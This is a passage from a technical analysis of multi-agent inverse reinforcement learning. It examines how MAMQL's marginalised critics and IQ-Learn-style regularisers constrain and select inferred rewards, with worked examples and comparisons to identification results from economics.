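1. All the agents act together under their current Boltzmann policies, and the algorithm stores the resulting transitions in a buffer.
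2. For each agent, the algorithm samples transitions from the demonstrations and the buffer and updates the critic with Garg and colleagues' single-agent loss.
3. It computes the marginal reward that the critic implies, Q̄_i(s, a_i) − γ E[V_i(s′)], and adjusts the joint reward network so that its average over the others' current policies comes close to this number.

Computing E[V_i(s′)] exactly requires the transitions for all |A|^(n−1) combinations of the other agents' actions, because the expectation is over both those actions and the next state. In the driving environment, with four cars and three actions each, there are 27 combinations for each state and each action of agent i. Haynam and colleagues replace the expectation with V_i(s′) for the single next state in the recorded transition.

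Haynam and colleagues describe this estimate as biased because the experts' actions led to s′ in the demonstrations, whereas the formula averages over the learned policies. An exact correction would reweight each transition by how much more or less likely the learned policies are to produce it than the experts' are. They judge the simpler estimate acceptable because the learned policies should become more like the experts' during training.

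This mismatch may even help with inferring rewards. Suppose a car edges forward into a state worth 2 if the other car slows and 0 if it doesn't. The expert drivers slow 90% of the time, but the half-trained policies slow only 60% of the time. Recorded transitions give an average next value of 1.8, and the formula with learned policies gives 1.2. The analyst wants the "biased" average of 1.8, because the experts chose their actions while driving among other experts, so their true rewards satisfy the Bellman equation with the experts' probabilities.

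A second bias remains even when the learned policies match the experts' exactly. In the experiments, the critic loss applies x − x²/4 to each estimated reward x. The average square of a noisy estimate is the square of its mean plus its variance, so estimating the reward from one next state adds a penalty of γ²/4 times the variance of V_i(s′). If the next state is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0, and γ is 0.9, the penalty is 0.20. More data won't remove this penalty, which pushes the critic towards value functions that differ little between the states the same action can lead to.

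This second bias does not arise for a single agent in a deterministic environment, because its state and action determine the next state. In a game, the next state can also vary with the other agents' choices, even if the environment is deterministic. The problem is therefore likely to be worse in the settings MAMQL was designed for.

### Critics that look similar

An independent learner, which treats the other agents as part of the environment, also has a critic that takes only the state and the learner's own action. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Inverse Design in Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a version that predicts the joint payoff from one agent's action. Such a critic cannot separate the others' changing actions from noise, and old data bias it once the others have changed their policies. A small replay buffer reduces this bias by discarding old data sooner.

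If the other agents' policies never change, the independent and marginalised critics have the same target, because the average outcome of an agent's own action is an average over the others' actions. The critics differ during training, because the independent critic reflects the mixture of old and new policies that produced its data, while Q̄_i is defined using only the current ones.

In practice, MAMQL is closer to independent learning than its definitions suggest. With the one-sample estimate, its critic update uses only the state, the agent's own action and the next state. No term averages explicitly over the others' actions, and the joint reward network does not feed back into the critic. Applying Garg and colleagues' method, IQ-Learn, to one agent and treating the others as part of the environment would give the same update. Yet Haynam and colleagues' independent IQ-Learn baseline earned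 much less reward than MAMQL in their tests. The form of the critic update cannot explain that gap, which may come from how they generated the training data, such as whether the baseline's agents learned while acting together.

Another of their baselines, "IQ-Learn MA", gives each agent's critic everyone's actions as input and otherwise leaves IQ-Learn unchanged. *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2024) describes a fully centralised version, in which the policy is a Boltzmann distribution over joint actions, as if one controller moved every agent. That makes sense for a team with a shared reward, but rivals' critics would each imply a different controller. The centralised version also scales badly, since the four cars already have 81 joint actions in each state.

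One could keep the joint critic and apply the Boltzmann formula to agent i's actions alone, holding the others' recorded actions fixed. This describes an agent that sees the others' moves before choosing its own. In the gem game with a partner who goes for purple 20% of the time, this agent would have an expected soft value of 2.25, compared with 1.80 for one that must choose without knowing the partner's move. The marginalised critic describes the second agent, because it averages over the others' actions before taking the log-sum-exp.

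Bui and colleagues' own method learns a factorised team critic. Each agent has a local critic that depends on what it observes and does, and "mixing networks" combine the agents' local values and rewards into team totals. IQ-Learn's loss is then applied to these totals. The loss stays convex in the local critics if the mixing networks are convex and never decrease when a local input rises. The factorisation lets agents with partial views learn from information about the whole team. However, a local critic is only one input to a team total, so it need not equal the agent's average value over the others' actions. The method also assumes that all the agents share one reward.

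### Agents that do not choose independently

The marginalised critic gives the right policy only if agent i's action is independent of the others' actions given the state. Otherwise, averaging over π_-i gives the wrong value. The others may coordinate among themselves, provided that π_-i is their joint distribution.

Yu and colleagues' equilibrium allows such correlation. Their agents revise their actions in turn, and each responds softly to what the others are currently doing. If the reward for hare in the stag hunt is lowered to 2 and λ = 1, this process settles so that both hunters choose stag 85% of the time, both choose hare 12% of the time, and they choose differently 3% of the time. Each hunter chooses stag 87% of the time overall. An analyst who assumed independence would infer from the 87% that stag is worth 1.89 more than hare, averaged over the partner's choices, but the true average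 difference is 3.21.

In the joint record, the hunter's log-odds of choosing stag are 4 when the partner hunts stag and −2 when the partner hunts hare. These are exactly the differences in the joint reward. An analyst who averaged over the partner's actions would lose this information and also get the average wrong.

Correlation can also come from a signal that the analyst didn't record, such as a traffic light. In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by departing from what its signal recommends. Yu and colleagues cite results showing that many decentralised, adaptive strategies converge to a correlated equilibrium rather than to the narrower Nash equilibrium. *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2018) treats correlated equilibrium as a separate inference problem, with its own linear constraints on the reward.

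Before using a marginalised critic, an analyst can check whether the agents' actions are correlated by comparing how often the actions occur together in a state with the product of their separate frequencies. In the modified stag hunt, both hunters choose stag 85% of the time, but they would do so 75% of the time if they chose independently. If an unrecorded signal explains the difference, adding it to the state restores independence.

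## How many constraints the marginalised critic places on the reward

A joint reward agrees with a marginalised critic if its averages over the other agents' actions equal the marginal rewards R̄_i(s, a_i) that the critic implies:

Σ π_-i(a_-i | s) R_i(s, a_i, a_-i) = R̄_i(s, a_i)  for every state s and own action a_i.

Haynam and colleagues point out that the marginalised critic places |S||A| constraints on agent i's reward. Averaging over the other agents' actions predates their method. In *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (2014), the goal was to recover one player's expected reward under the opponent's policy. That expected reward has one entry for each pair of a state and the player's own action.

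### Counting equations and unknowns

The |S||A| equations are consistent and independent. Each entry R_i(s, a_i, a_-i) appears only in the equation for s and a_i, so no two equations share an unknown. Each equation also has at least one non-zero coefficient, because the other agents' action probabilities sum to 1. Every equation therefore removes exactly one dimension from the space of possible rewards.

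A full table of the joint reward has |S||A|^n entries, so the number of dimensions still free is

|S||A|^n − |S||A| = |S||A|(|A|^(n−1) − 1).

With 100 states, five actions and two agents, the reward table has 2,500 entries and 500 constraints, which leaves 2,000 dimensions free. With four agents, the table has 62,500 entries but still only 500 constraints, which leaves 62,000 dimensions free.

These free dimensions form the null space of the constraints. Suppose we add a change D(s, a_i, a_-i) to the joint reward. Every constraint still holds exactly when

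Σ π_-i(a_-i | s) D(s, a_i, a_-i) = 0  for every s and a_i.

For each state and each of the agent's own actions, the change must average to zero over the others' actions, weighted by their probability under the others' policy.

In the one-choice gem game, the partner goes for a purple gem with probability 0.2, and the marginal reward for going for purple is 1.2. Each row of the table gives a joint reward that averages to 1.2 over the partner's choices.

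| Reward if the partner also goes for purple | Reward if the partner does not | What the agent would want |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Needs the partner |
| 2 | 1 | Prefers company |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | Indifferent to the partner |
| 0 | 1.5 | Prefers to be alone |
| −2 | 2 | Loses by having company |

The first row is the true reward. Between rows, the first entry falls by 4 for every 1 added to the second, because the partner is four times as likely not to go for purple as to go for it. The reward for a gem of the agent's own colour can vary in the same way. Its true value is 1 whatever the partner does, but a reward of 5 when the partner goes for purple and 0 otherwise would have the same average. Each agent's reward therefore has four unknowns, and the critic places two constraints on them, which leaves two free dimensions.

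The rows range from a cooperative agent to one that avoids its partner, and all of them fit the same critic. *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?* (Liu and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem for firms. A payoff that is high when a rival is in the market and low when the rival is out can look identical to one that never depends on the rival.

A reward that ignores the other agents' actions always fits, because setting R_i(s, a_i, a_-i) equal to R̄_i(s, a_i) for all a_-i satisfies every constraint, whatever the critic. So a single set of marginalised critics is never enough to establish that an agent's reward depends directly on the others' current actions. Those actions can still matter to an agent with such a reward, because they affect the next state.

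With more than two agents, the constraints also don't determine which of the others the agent cares about. Suppose a driver pulls out while a red car and a blue car approach, and each fails to slow down 10% of the time. A penalty of 4 when the red car fails to slow averages −0.4, and so does a penalty of 4 when the blue car fails to slow.

### What behaviour contributes to the critic

So far the critic's numbers have been taken as given, but nobody observes a critic. Agent i's policy supplies only |A| − 1 independent probabilities per state, and the theorem for a single soft agent applies to the induced MDP. For any function V_i of the state, the marginal reward

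R̄_i(s, a_i) = log π_i(a_i | s) + V_i(s) − γ Σ_s′ P̄_i(s′ | s, a_i) V_i(s′)

fits agent i's behaviour, and the analyst or the algorithm has to choose V_i. Of the |S||A| constraints that a critic places on the joint reward, |S|(|A| − 1) therefore come from behaviour and |S| from the choice of value function.

We can also see this from the equations. Agent i's value function V_i depends on its reward because it is the expected discounted total of rewards and entropy bonuses under everyone's policies. Suppose the analyst substitutes this total for V_i instead of choosing a function. In each state, multiplying the |A| equations by agent i's action probabilities and adding them then gives the definition of V_i, which is true for every reward. One equation per state is therefore redundant, and |A| − 1 remain.

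The gem game shows what can go wrong when we treat the critic as data. The agent goes for purple 55% of the time, so we can infer that purple is worth 0.2 more on average than the agent's own colour. The true marginal rewards are 1.2 and 1, and the true value of the game is 1.80. A critic with a value of 0 fits the behaviour equally well, but its marginal rewards are −0.60 and −0.80. The true joint reward of 6 and 0 averages 1.2, so it violates this critic's constraints even though it produced the behaviour. The error is harmless here because it shifts every reward by the same amount, but it may not be harmless in a game with several states.

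Given behaviour alone, then, the joint reward has

|S||A|^n − |S|(|A| − 1)

free dimensions. All of them come from two sources. One is the set of changes that average to zero under the others' policy. The other is potential shaping, in the form Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a_i, a_-i], which contributes |S| dimensions as it does for a single agent.

The two sets overlap only at zero, so their dimensions add. If a shaping change averaged to zero for each of the agent's own actions, Φ(s) would equal γ times an average of Φ over the next states, in every state s. The largest absolute value of Φ would then be at most γ times itself, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere.

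Liu and Lin's smallest dynamic example has two states and two players with two actions each. One player's payoff has eight entries. That player's behaviour in a single environment gives two equations, while a critic would give four. Behaviour therefore leaves six dimensions free, of which four are changes that average to zero and two are shaping. Liu and Lin also prove that the shaping dimensions remain however many rival policies the analyst observes, as long as the transition probabilities stay the same.

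*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of how economists estimate such models, separates the problem into the same two levels. With a known discount factor and an anchor action, choices determine a firm's expected payoff for each state and own action, because the anchor supplies the missing |S| constraints. The payoff as a function of all firms' actions has more dimensions, so recovering it requires further restrictions.

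According to the survey, a model without further restrictions can explain the choices equally well with any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. All the counts above assume that the analyst knows γ.

With a single agent, there are no other agents' actions to average over, so the reward is undetermined only through the choice of value function. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes that choice by estimating one member of the feasible set, a least-squares reward. In a game, a good choice of value function would still leave undetermined any change to the reward that averages to zero over the other agents' actions.

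### The count in MAMQL's test environments

Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three environments. Gems is the grid world described earlier, in which each agent can move in four directions or stop. In Overcooked, two agents prepare and deliver onion soup, and each has an additional action for interacting with objects. In the third, four cars negotiate an intersection, and each can slow down, keep its speed or speed up. The table gives the counts for one agent's reward in one state.

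| Environment | Agents | Actions each | Constraints from the critic | Constraints from behaviour | Unknown rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 |
| Overcooked | 2 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 36 |
| Intersection | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 81 |

The intersection has the fewest actions, and its reward is the least constrained. Each of a driver's own actions has 27 rewards, one for each combination of the other drivers' actions, and the critic gives only their average. Behaviour leaves 79 of the reward's 81 dimensions undetermined, compared with 21 of 25 in Gems and 31 of 36 in Overcooked.

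In Overcooked, each agent earns 10 whenever either delivers a soup. Suppose the partner delivers half the time in some state. A reward of 10 for the partner's delivery then averages 5 in that state, the same as a flat reward of 5 for being there. A marginalised critic therefore can't rule out the flat reward, even though it might seem an odd thing to want.

The true rewards in all three environments are much simpler than a full table. An analyst who knew this could rule out most of the alternatives, but they would have to learn it from something other than the critic.

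### The same count in economics

Economists faced this problem when they tried to infer firms' profits from decisions such as whether to enter a market. *Asymptotic Least Squares Estimators for Dynamic Games* (Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler, 2007) extends dynamic discrete choice models to players who all move at once. The private payoff shocks can be arbitrarily large, so every action has positive probability and the equilibrium conditions are equations rather than inequalities.

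Each equation compares one action with a baseline action, such as staying out of the market. For each other action, the player would be indifferent between it and the baseline at some size of shock. An analyst who knows the distribution of the shocks can work out this size from the choice frequencies. Setting the values of the two actions equal at that shock gives one equation, which is linear in the player's payoffs averaged over the rivals' actions.

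Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler write N for the number of players, K + 1 for the number of actions and m_s for the number of states. Their Proposition 2 states that, with a known discount factor and shock distribution, behaviour can identify at most K·m_s·N of the (K + 1)^N·m_s·N payoff parameters. With |A| = K + 1, |S| = m_s and n = N, this is n|S|(|A| − 1) equations for n|S||A|^n unknowns, the count from behaviour summed over all players.

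The count in the proposition is an upper bound because some of the equations may be redundant. In the soft model none are, since the free dimensions counted above imply exactly |S|(|A| − 1) constraints per agent. The proposition also covers shock distributions other than the Gumbel, so the shortage of constraints is not limited to Boltzmann policies.

Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler conclude that the number of equations grows linearly with the number of players, whereas the number of restrictions an analyst must add grows exponentially. This is true for a fixed number of states. In their own model, however, each player has a separate state with L possible values, so N players give m_s = L^N states and the number of equations also grows exponentially. If each player has two actions and two possible state values, two players give 8 equations for 32 payoffs, or 4 payoffs per equation. Five players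 give 160 equations for 5,120 payoffs, or 32 per equation.

The exponential gap comes from simultaneous moves. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (Blevins, 2025) analyses a model in which firms act at random moments, so no two move at the same instant. The payoff from a move depends on the state and on the firm's own action, and rivals affect it only through the state. Each player's payoffs then require two further restrictions per state, however many players there are. Blevins contrasts this with the exponential number in Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's model. However, a model like this can't describe a reward that two agents earn only by acting together, as with the purple gems.

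### Where Freihaut and Ramponi's count goes wrong

Freihaut and Ramponi argue that, with two players, assuming a zero-sum game would not make the full reward identifiable, because the system has 2|S||A| − 2 independent equations and (|S||A||B|)² unknowns, where B is the second player's set of actions. Their conclusion is right, but both numbers are wrong.

Take a zero-sum game in which both players have |A| actions. The second player's reward is the negative of the first player's, so there is a single table to find, with |S||A|² entries. In each state, the first player's policy supplies |A| − 1 independent probabilities, and so does the second player's. The total is

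2|S|(|A| − 1) = 2|S||A| − 2|S|.

Freihaut and Ramponi subtract 2 because each player's probabilities sum to 1. This constraint holds in every state, so the correct subtraction is 2 per state. Liao and colleagues correctly find m + n − 2 linear equations for a zero-sum game with an m × n payoff matrix, and they write down the same system for each state of a Markov game. The two counts agree only when there is one state.

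The formula would also be wrong if the critics were known. Each state would then have 2|A| averages, one for each action of each player. One of these is redundant, because averaging the first player's marginal rewards over its own policy gives the negative of the same average for the second player. That leaves 2|S||A| − |S| equations across all states.

The unknowns are the entries of the reward function, one for each combination of a state and the two players' actions. There are |S||A||B| of them in a zero-sum game, and twice as many if each player has its own reward. The square in Freihaut and Ramponi's count may be a slip for this factor of two. With 100 states and five actions per player, their formulas give 998 equations for 6.25 million unknowns. The correct figures are 800 equations for 2,500 unknowns in the zero-sum game, or 5,000 unknowns with separate rewards. The reward is underdetermined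 in every case, but the gap is far smaller than in the published count.

A lemma in the same paper leads to the correct number of free dimensions. One can build a feasible reward for one player by choosing any value function and then choosing the rewards against all but one of the partner's actions. The averaging equation determines the remaining rewards. This gives |S| free choices for the value function and |S||A|(|B| − 1) for the rewards, which together equal the count from behaviour for two agents.

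### Rare and missing actions

The lemma's last step divides by the probability of the partner's remaining action, so it magnifies any error in the marginal reward when that action is rare. Suppose an analyst already knows that going for purple alone is worth nothing. The reward for going together is then the marginal reward divided by the probability that the partner goes for purple, or 1.2/0.2 = 6. If the estimate of the marginal reward is off by 0.1, the answer is off by 0.5. With a partner who goes for purple 1% of the time, the same error would put the answer off by 10.

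To control such errors, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that every action has a minimum probability in every state. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of this minimum, so halving the minimum multiplies the bound by 16. A better method might need fewer samples, and a tighter proof might lower the bound, but no method can recover a reward from a partner action that has zero weight in the average.

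Real data can come close to this. Liu and Lin examined 2,204 route-quarters in which American Airlines and Southwest both appeared, and Southwest was active in 95.4% of them. American's average payoff would stay the same if its payoff were lowered by 1 whenever Southwest was active and raised by about 21 whenever Southwest was inactive.

If the partner never takes an action, the corresponding reward has a coefficient of zero and drops out of the equation. The number of constraints stays the same, because the partner must take some action, but the null space changes shape. When the partner mixes its actions, changing one reward requires an offsetting change to another, whereas the reward against an action the partner never takes can have any value without an offset.

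In the extreme case, the partner is deterministic and each equation involves just one unknown. In Gems, the critic would then fix exactly the values of the 5 rewards, out of 25 in each state, that are against the action the partner takes. The other 20 could be anything, so the null space still has dimension 20, as it did with a partner who mixed its actions.

In Freihaut and Ramponi's stag hunt, Nash play likewise leaves each hunter's rewards unconstrained when the other hunts hare. Their general formula for deterministic equilibria contradicts this example. As printed, it allows a free term only when the other agents take their equilibrium actions and agent i does not, which would force the first hunter's rewards for stag and hare to be equal whenever the second hunts hare. The example is correct and the formula is too narrow, because no equilibrium condition involves those rewards.

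A soft agent is never fully deterministic, but demonstrators may not be soft agents. Haynam and colleagues took their demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning, including a deep Q-network for the intersection. Such policies often choose one action nearly all the time. If these did, the demonstrations contain little information about the rewards when the partner takes other actions.

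### States that nobody visits

In a state that never occurs in the demonstrations, the analyst knows neither the agent's own policy nor the others', so all |A|^n rewards there are unconstrained, as is the state's value. This does not weaken the constraints at states that do occur, because the expected next values in those constraints average over what the others actually do and give no weight to states that never follow.

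A game can have more unvisited states than a single agent's problem, because the other agents also affect which states are reached. If the other driver at a junction always gives way, the demonstrations will never include the moments after both cars pull out. A reward that favours a near miss there fits the demonstrations as well as one that heavily penalises it.

MAMQL fits the joint reward in states that the learned policies visit, not in those from the demonstrations, so a state that the experts often reached may get little weight if the learned agents rarely reach it. It also uses the learned policies to compute the averages. Suppose the learned partner goes for purple 30% of the time instead of 20%, while the critic still gives a marginal reward of 1.2. The true reward of 6 and 0 would then average 1.8, so the fit would yield something like 4 and 0 instead.

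MAMQL also stores the joint reward in a neural network, whereas the proof that the equations are independent assumes a table in which every entry can vary separately. In a network, the same parameters affect many states, so fitting the reward in one state changes it in others. This matters most at the intersection, where states are continuous and will almost never recur. The learned reward for an unvisited state, or against an action nobody took, depends on how the network generalises.

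## How the regulariser on the critic selects a value function

MAMQL's first regulariser, φ, is part of the loss that trains each marginalised critic. Behaviour doesn't determine the value function, so the loss has to select one. Both the loss and φ come from IQ-Learn. Each agent in a game faces an induced single-agent problem, so the single-agent case is enough to show how they work.

### Deriving the loss

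IQ-Learn starts from the objective introduced earlier, in which the analyst looks for a reward that favours the expert over its strongest rival, minus a penalty ψ(r). Garg and colleagues take the penalty to be an average over the expert's data, ψ(r) = E_expert[r − φ(r)], where φ is a concave function of a single reward. The r in the penalty cancels the expert's own term and leaves

max over r, min over π:  E_expert[φ(r)] − E_π[r] − H(π).

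The expectations here are discounted averages, in which step t has weight (1 − γ)γ^t.

The rival policy π appears only in the last two terms. The strongest rival maximises reward plus entropy, so it is an ordinary soft agent, and its total is (1 − γ) times its expected soft value at the starting state s₀. This solves the inner problem. For the outer one, Garg and colleagues search over critics instead of rewards. Any critic Q implies the reward r_Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = log Σ_b exp Q(s, b), and each reward corresponds to exactly one critic. The problem becomes the maximisation of a single function:

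J(Q) = E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

### Without a penalty, the loss is a likelihood

Suppose φ(x) = x, which makes the penalty zero. The last term of J can then be computed from the expert's data. Along any path, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) telescopes to V(s₀), so (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] equals E_expert[V(s) − γV(s′)]. After this substitution the terms in V(s′) cancel:

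J(Q) = E_expert[Q(s, a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π_Q(a | s)],

where π_Q is the Boltzmann policy of Q. This is the average log-likelihood of the expert's actions. Training the critic would amount to fitting a policy that predicts those actions, as in plain imitation learning.

Adding any function c(s) to the critic raises V(s) by c(s) and leaves the likelihood unchanged. The implied reward changes by c(s) − γ E[c(s′)], which is potential shaping. The likelihood therefore cannot determine any of the |S| shaping dimensions, however much data the analyst has.

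The exact cancellation depends on where the samples come from. Garg and colleagues estimate the last term of J from a mixture of expert transitions and the learner's own when they can run the environment. The cancellation still holds with proper discount weights, because the sum telescopes for any policy. If the algorithm samples evenly from a buffer instead, J increases when values rise in states that the expert visits more often than the learner. This unintended effect fades as the learner starts to visit the same states as the expert.

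### What the quadratic term adds

The usual choice is φ(x) = x − x²/4. It is known as the χ² choice, because the objective then measures the distance between the expert's behaviour and the learner's by the χ² divergence. On the expert's own data, the objective becomes

J(Q) = E_expert[log π_Q(a | s)] − ¼ E_expert[r_Q(s, a)²].

Only the second term depends on c. Among critics with the same policy, it favours the one whose rewards on the expert's data have the smallest average square. Garg and colleagues note that this version of the loss matches that of conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed data, on a task where every reward is zero.

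The table shows rewards for the bus owner from earlier, whose engine is new in 36% of periods in the long run. The first column repeats the rewards that follow if replacing an engine has a known payoff of zero. The second gives the rewards with the smallest average square among those that fit the behaviour exactly. The third gives the rewards that maximise the χ² objective, which trades off fit against keeping rewards small.

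| | Replacing pays zero | Smallest squares, exact fit | χ² objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a new engine | 3.65 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Replace a new engine | 0 | −1.76 | −1.28 |
| Run a worn engine | 1.45 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| Replace a worn engine | 0 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| V(new) | 23.03 | 5.42 | 5.49 |
| V(worn) | 21.42 | 5.73 | 5.78 |
| Average squared reward | 4.95 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Probability of running a new engine | 90% | 90% | 84% |
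| Probability of running a worn engine | 50% | 50% | 52% |

The owner's rewards differ between the first two columns. In the first, running a worn engine has a reward 1.45 higher than replacing it, whereas in the second, replacing it has a reward 0.28 higher, and a worn engine has a higher value than a new one. The owner's behaviour gives no reason to favour the second set of rewards, which comes entirely from regularising towards small rewards.

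The rewards in the second column also average zero over the owner's decisions. This always happens with an exact fit, because the fit leaves the overall level of the rewards free and their average square is smallest when their mean is zero. An owner who loved the job would therefore be assigned the same rewards as one who hated it.

### The cost in fit

At the maximum of the χ² objective, Garg and colleagues show that the reward satisfies

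r(s, a) = 2(1 − ρ(s, a)/ρ_E(s, a)),

where ρ and ρ_E are the discounted shares of time that the learned policy and the expert spend taking action a in state s. If the two matched everywhere, every reward would be zero. But zero rewards would make the learned policy uniform, so it cannot match an expert that has any preferences. The learned rewards are a measure of the remaining mismatch. In the third column, replacing a new engine makes up 1.64 times as large a share of the fitted owner's decisions as of the real owner's, and 2(1 − 1.64) is the −1.28 in the table.

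Garg and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation can leave the learned policy slightly different from the expert's. The size of the difference depends on the weight of the penalty, which they vary by using φ(x) = x − x²/(4α). With α = 100, the fitted owner runs a new engine 89.9% of the time and a worn one 50.0% of the time, and the rewards are within 0.01 of those in the second column. Lowering the temperature has the same effect as raising α. Garg and colleagues used temperatures of 0.01 or less in their main experiments, and with the original φ, a temperature of 0.01 is equivalent to α = 100 once rewards are measured in units of the temperature. Haynam and colleagues use the original φ, so at a temperature of 1 the full penalty would apply to their critics, as in the third column.

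Other concave functions produce other rewards. If the learned policy matched the expert, the reward would approach 0 everywhere with the function for the χ² divergence, 1 with the function for the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, and −1 with the function for the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. Garg and colleagues compared several divergences on a simulated lunar lander, using one demonstration and ten random seeds. The χ², Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger versions landed about equally well, and a Kullback–Leibler version did worse, so good performance doesn't single out one of these rewards.

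### Which data the penalty covers

With the penalty on expert data alone, the formula above caps rewards at 2 but has no lower limit, because the learner may often do something that the expert almost never does. In continuous control tasks this made training unstable, and Garg and colleagues' code penalised squared rewards on the learner's data too. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what that change does. With equal weight on the two sources and a penalty of strength c, the best reward for a given policy is

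r(s, a) = (1/c) (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π),

where d_E and d_π are the two shares of time at (s, a). It always lies between −1/c and 1/c. They also show that maximising the objective over critics is the same as a least-squares regression that pulls rewards towards 1/c on the expert's transitions and −1/c on the learner's. At c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, action-values without entropy bonuses must lie between −100 and 100, and Al-Hafez and colleagues clip their training targets to that range.

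The analyst then sets the scale of the critic by choosing c. The method would still assign rewards between −1/c and 1/c to an agent that cares ten times as much about everything.

The mixture of data also matters, because the penalty weights each state-action pair by its frequency. Weighting the bus owner's four options equally, while still fitting the behaviour exactly, would change the rewards in the second column from 0.16, −1.76, −0.12 and 0.16 to 0.59, −1.37, 0.27 and 0.51. As the learner approaches the expert, the mixture approaches the expert's distribution and this difference disappears.

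Al-Hafez and colleagues also warn that the expert half of the regression does not fix the scale of the critic unless the trajectory reaches an absorbing state, which an agent never leaves. Suppose a recording stops before reaching one and never visits the same state twice, and the environment is deterministic. Add 1 to the value of the first state, 1/γ to the second, 1/γ² to the third, and so on, and shift the critic by the same amount at each state. Each recorded reward changes by the addition at its own state minus γ times the addition at the next, which is zero. Neither the likelihood nor the penalty on these data changes, so one dimension per recording remains undetermined even with the regulariser. At γ = 0.9, the addition has grown to 2.9 after ten steps. A neural network that generalises between states may remove this freedom, but the value function then depends on the network's generalisation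 rather than on φ.

To avoid this, LS-IQ gives every demonstrated action the same fixed target, the largest value the critic can take. Al-Hafez and colleagues found that this helped a great deal in simulated robot tasks, although they justify it only intuitively. It seems worse for inferring rewards, because the bus owner's common and rare choices would have the same target, and only the learner's half of the regression could separate them.

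Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, replace the two fixed targets with learned ones. Their penalty is

E_expert[(r − λ_E)²] + E_π[(r − λ_π)²],

and each target moves towards the current average reward on its own data. If the targets have caught up with those averages, the penalty is simply the variance of the reward within each data set. Adding a constant to every reward then costs nothing. When the learner matches the expert, the method selects the same rewards as the smallest-squares rule plus an arbitrary constant, which depends on where the targets started. In the experiments they started at 10 and 5.

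Karimi and Ebadzadeh argue that the learned rewards stay between the two targets, but their proof minimises the penalty alone. The full objective also increases with the gap between the expert's average reward and the learner's. If the penalty has weight c, a transition that only the expert makes therefore gets a reward of λ_E + 1/(2c), which is above its target. The target then moves up towards the reward, which raises the reward again. Slow updates limit this drift, and Karimi and Ebadzadeh found that training became unstable when the learner's target moved quickly. With slow updates, their method reached expert level on a simulated humanoid from three demonstrations, while none of the methods they compared it with did.

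### A definite target for estimation

The χ² objective fits the policy and selects the value function at the same time, so the selection distorts the fit. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* separates the two steps. The first estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood. The second keeps that policy fixed and chooses the function V that minimises

E_expert[(log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)])²].

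The expectation is over the states and actions the expert visits in the long run. The expression in brackets is the general formula for a compatible reward at temperature 1, so the result is the compatible reward with the smallest average square. The second column of the table is this least-squares reward for the bus owner.

The regulariser selects a unique value function, because changing V by a function f changes the reward by at least (1 − γ) times the size of f, where size is the root mean square over the expert's data. The selection is weak when γ is close to 1; at γ = 0.99, for example, values can shift by 100 while rewards shift by only 1.

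Because the least-squares reward is unique, estimation error is well defined, and analysts who estimate it converge to the same answer. The paper proves that the second step magnifies errors in the estimated policy by at most a logarithmic factor. If the policy has a fixed number of parameters and the model includes the true policy, the squared error in the reward shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N for N observations. It shrinks more slowly if the expert takes a long time to move around the state space, since successive observations then carry less new information.

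These guarantees concern the distance to the least-squares reward, which can be far from the agent's actual reward. The paper states that its criterion selects a representative without removing the ambiguity.

### Preference or identification

Kang makes the same point about IQ-Learn, where the regulariser alone selects the value function. Kang calls this choice a "penalty preference" and considers it materially weaker than fixing the payoff of an anchor action.

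One reply is that many users don't need the true reward. For imitation, any reward in the class works, and a rule that keeps training stable is a good way to choose one. IQ-Learn's results support this. From a single demonstration, it scored 5,227 on the simulated humanoid, while the expert scored 5,313.

Garg and colleagues go further and present their rewards as suitable for IRL, citing correlations with the true rewards that range from 0.67 on the video game Pong to 0.99 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. On Hopper they compared total rewards over whole episodes, where shaping largely cancels. A high correlation is therefore good evidence about the policy but little evidence about whether the method selected the right value function. They also list the recovered rewards' dependence on the environment's dynamics as a limitation.

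A second reply, that a fixed convention at least makes estimates comparable, is true only for agents in the same environment, where two agents have the same least-squares reward exactly when they have the same policy. The owner in the first column of the table and the operator from earlier have the same rewards, but the operator hands the bus back after one period. Under the least-squares rule, the operator's estimated reward for running a worn engine is 1.45 higher than for replacing it, which is correct, while the owner's is 0.28 lower. An analyst who compared the two estimates would wrongly conclude that the owner and the operator have different rewards.

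An anchor action would give 1.45 for both, provided that replacing an engine really has a reward of zero. Kang's distinction is essentially that the anchor is an assumption about the agent, which an analyst might check against the price of an engine, while the preference for small rewards assumes nothing about the agent that could be checked. Using that preference seems fair for imitation or as a reporting standard within one environment, but it seems a mistake to read its output as what the agent wants.

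Besides imitating the demonstrations, MAMQL fits the joint reward to the marginal rewards that the critic implies. In the one-choice gem game, a light χ² penalty would lower these marginal rewards by the same amount, from 1.2 and 1 to 0.09 and −0.11. In a game with several states, the errors can differ between actions, as they do for the bus owner, and fitting the joint reward then carries them into it.

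## How the regulariser on the joint reward selects among the remaining candidates

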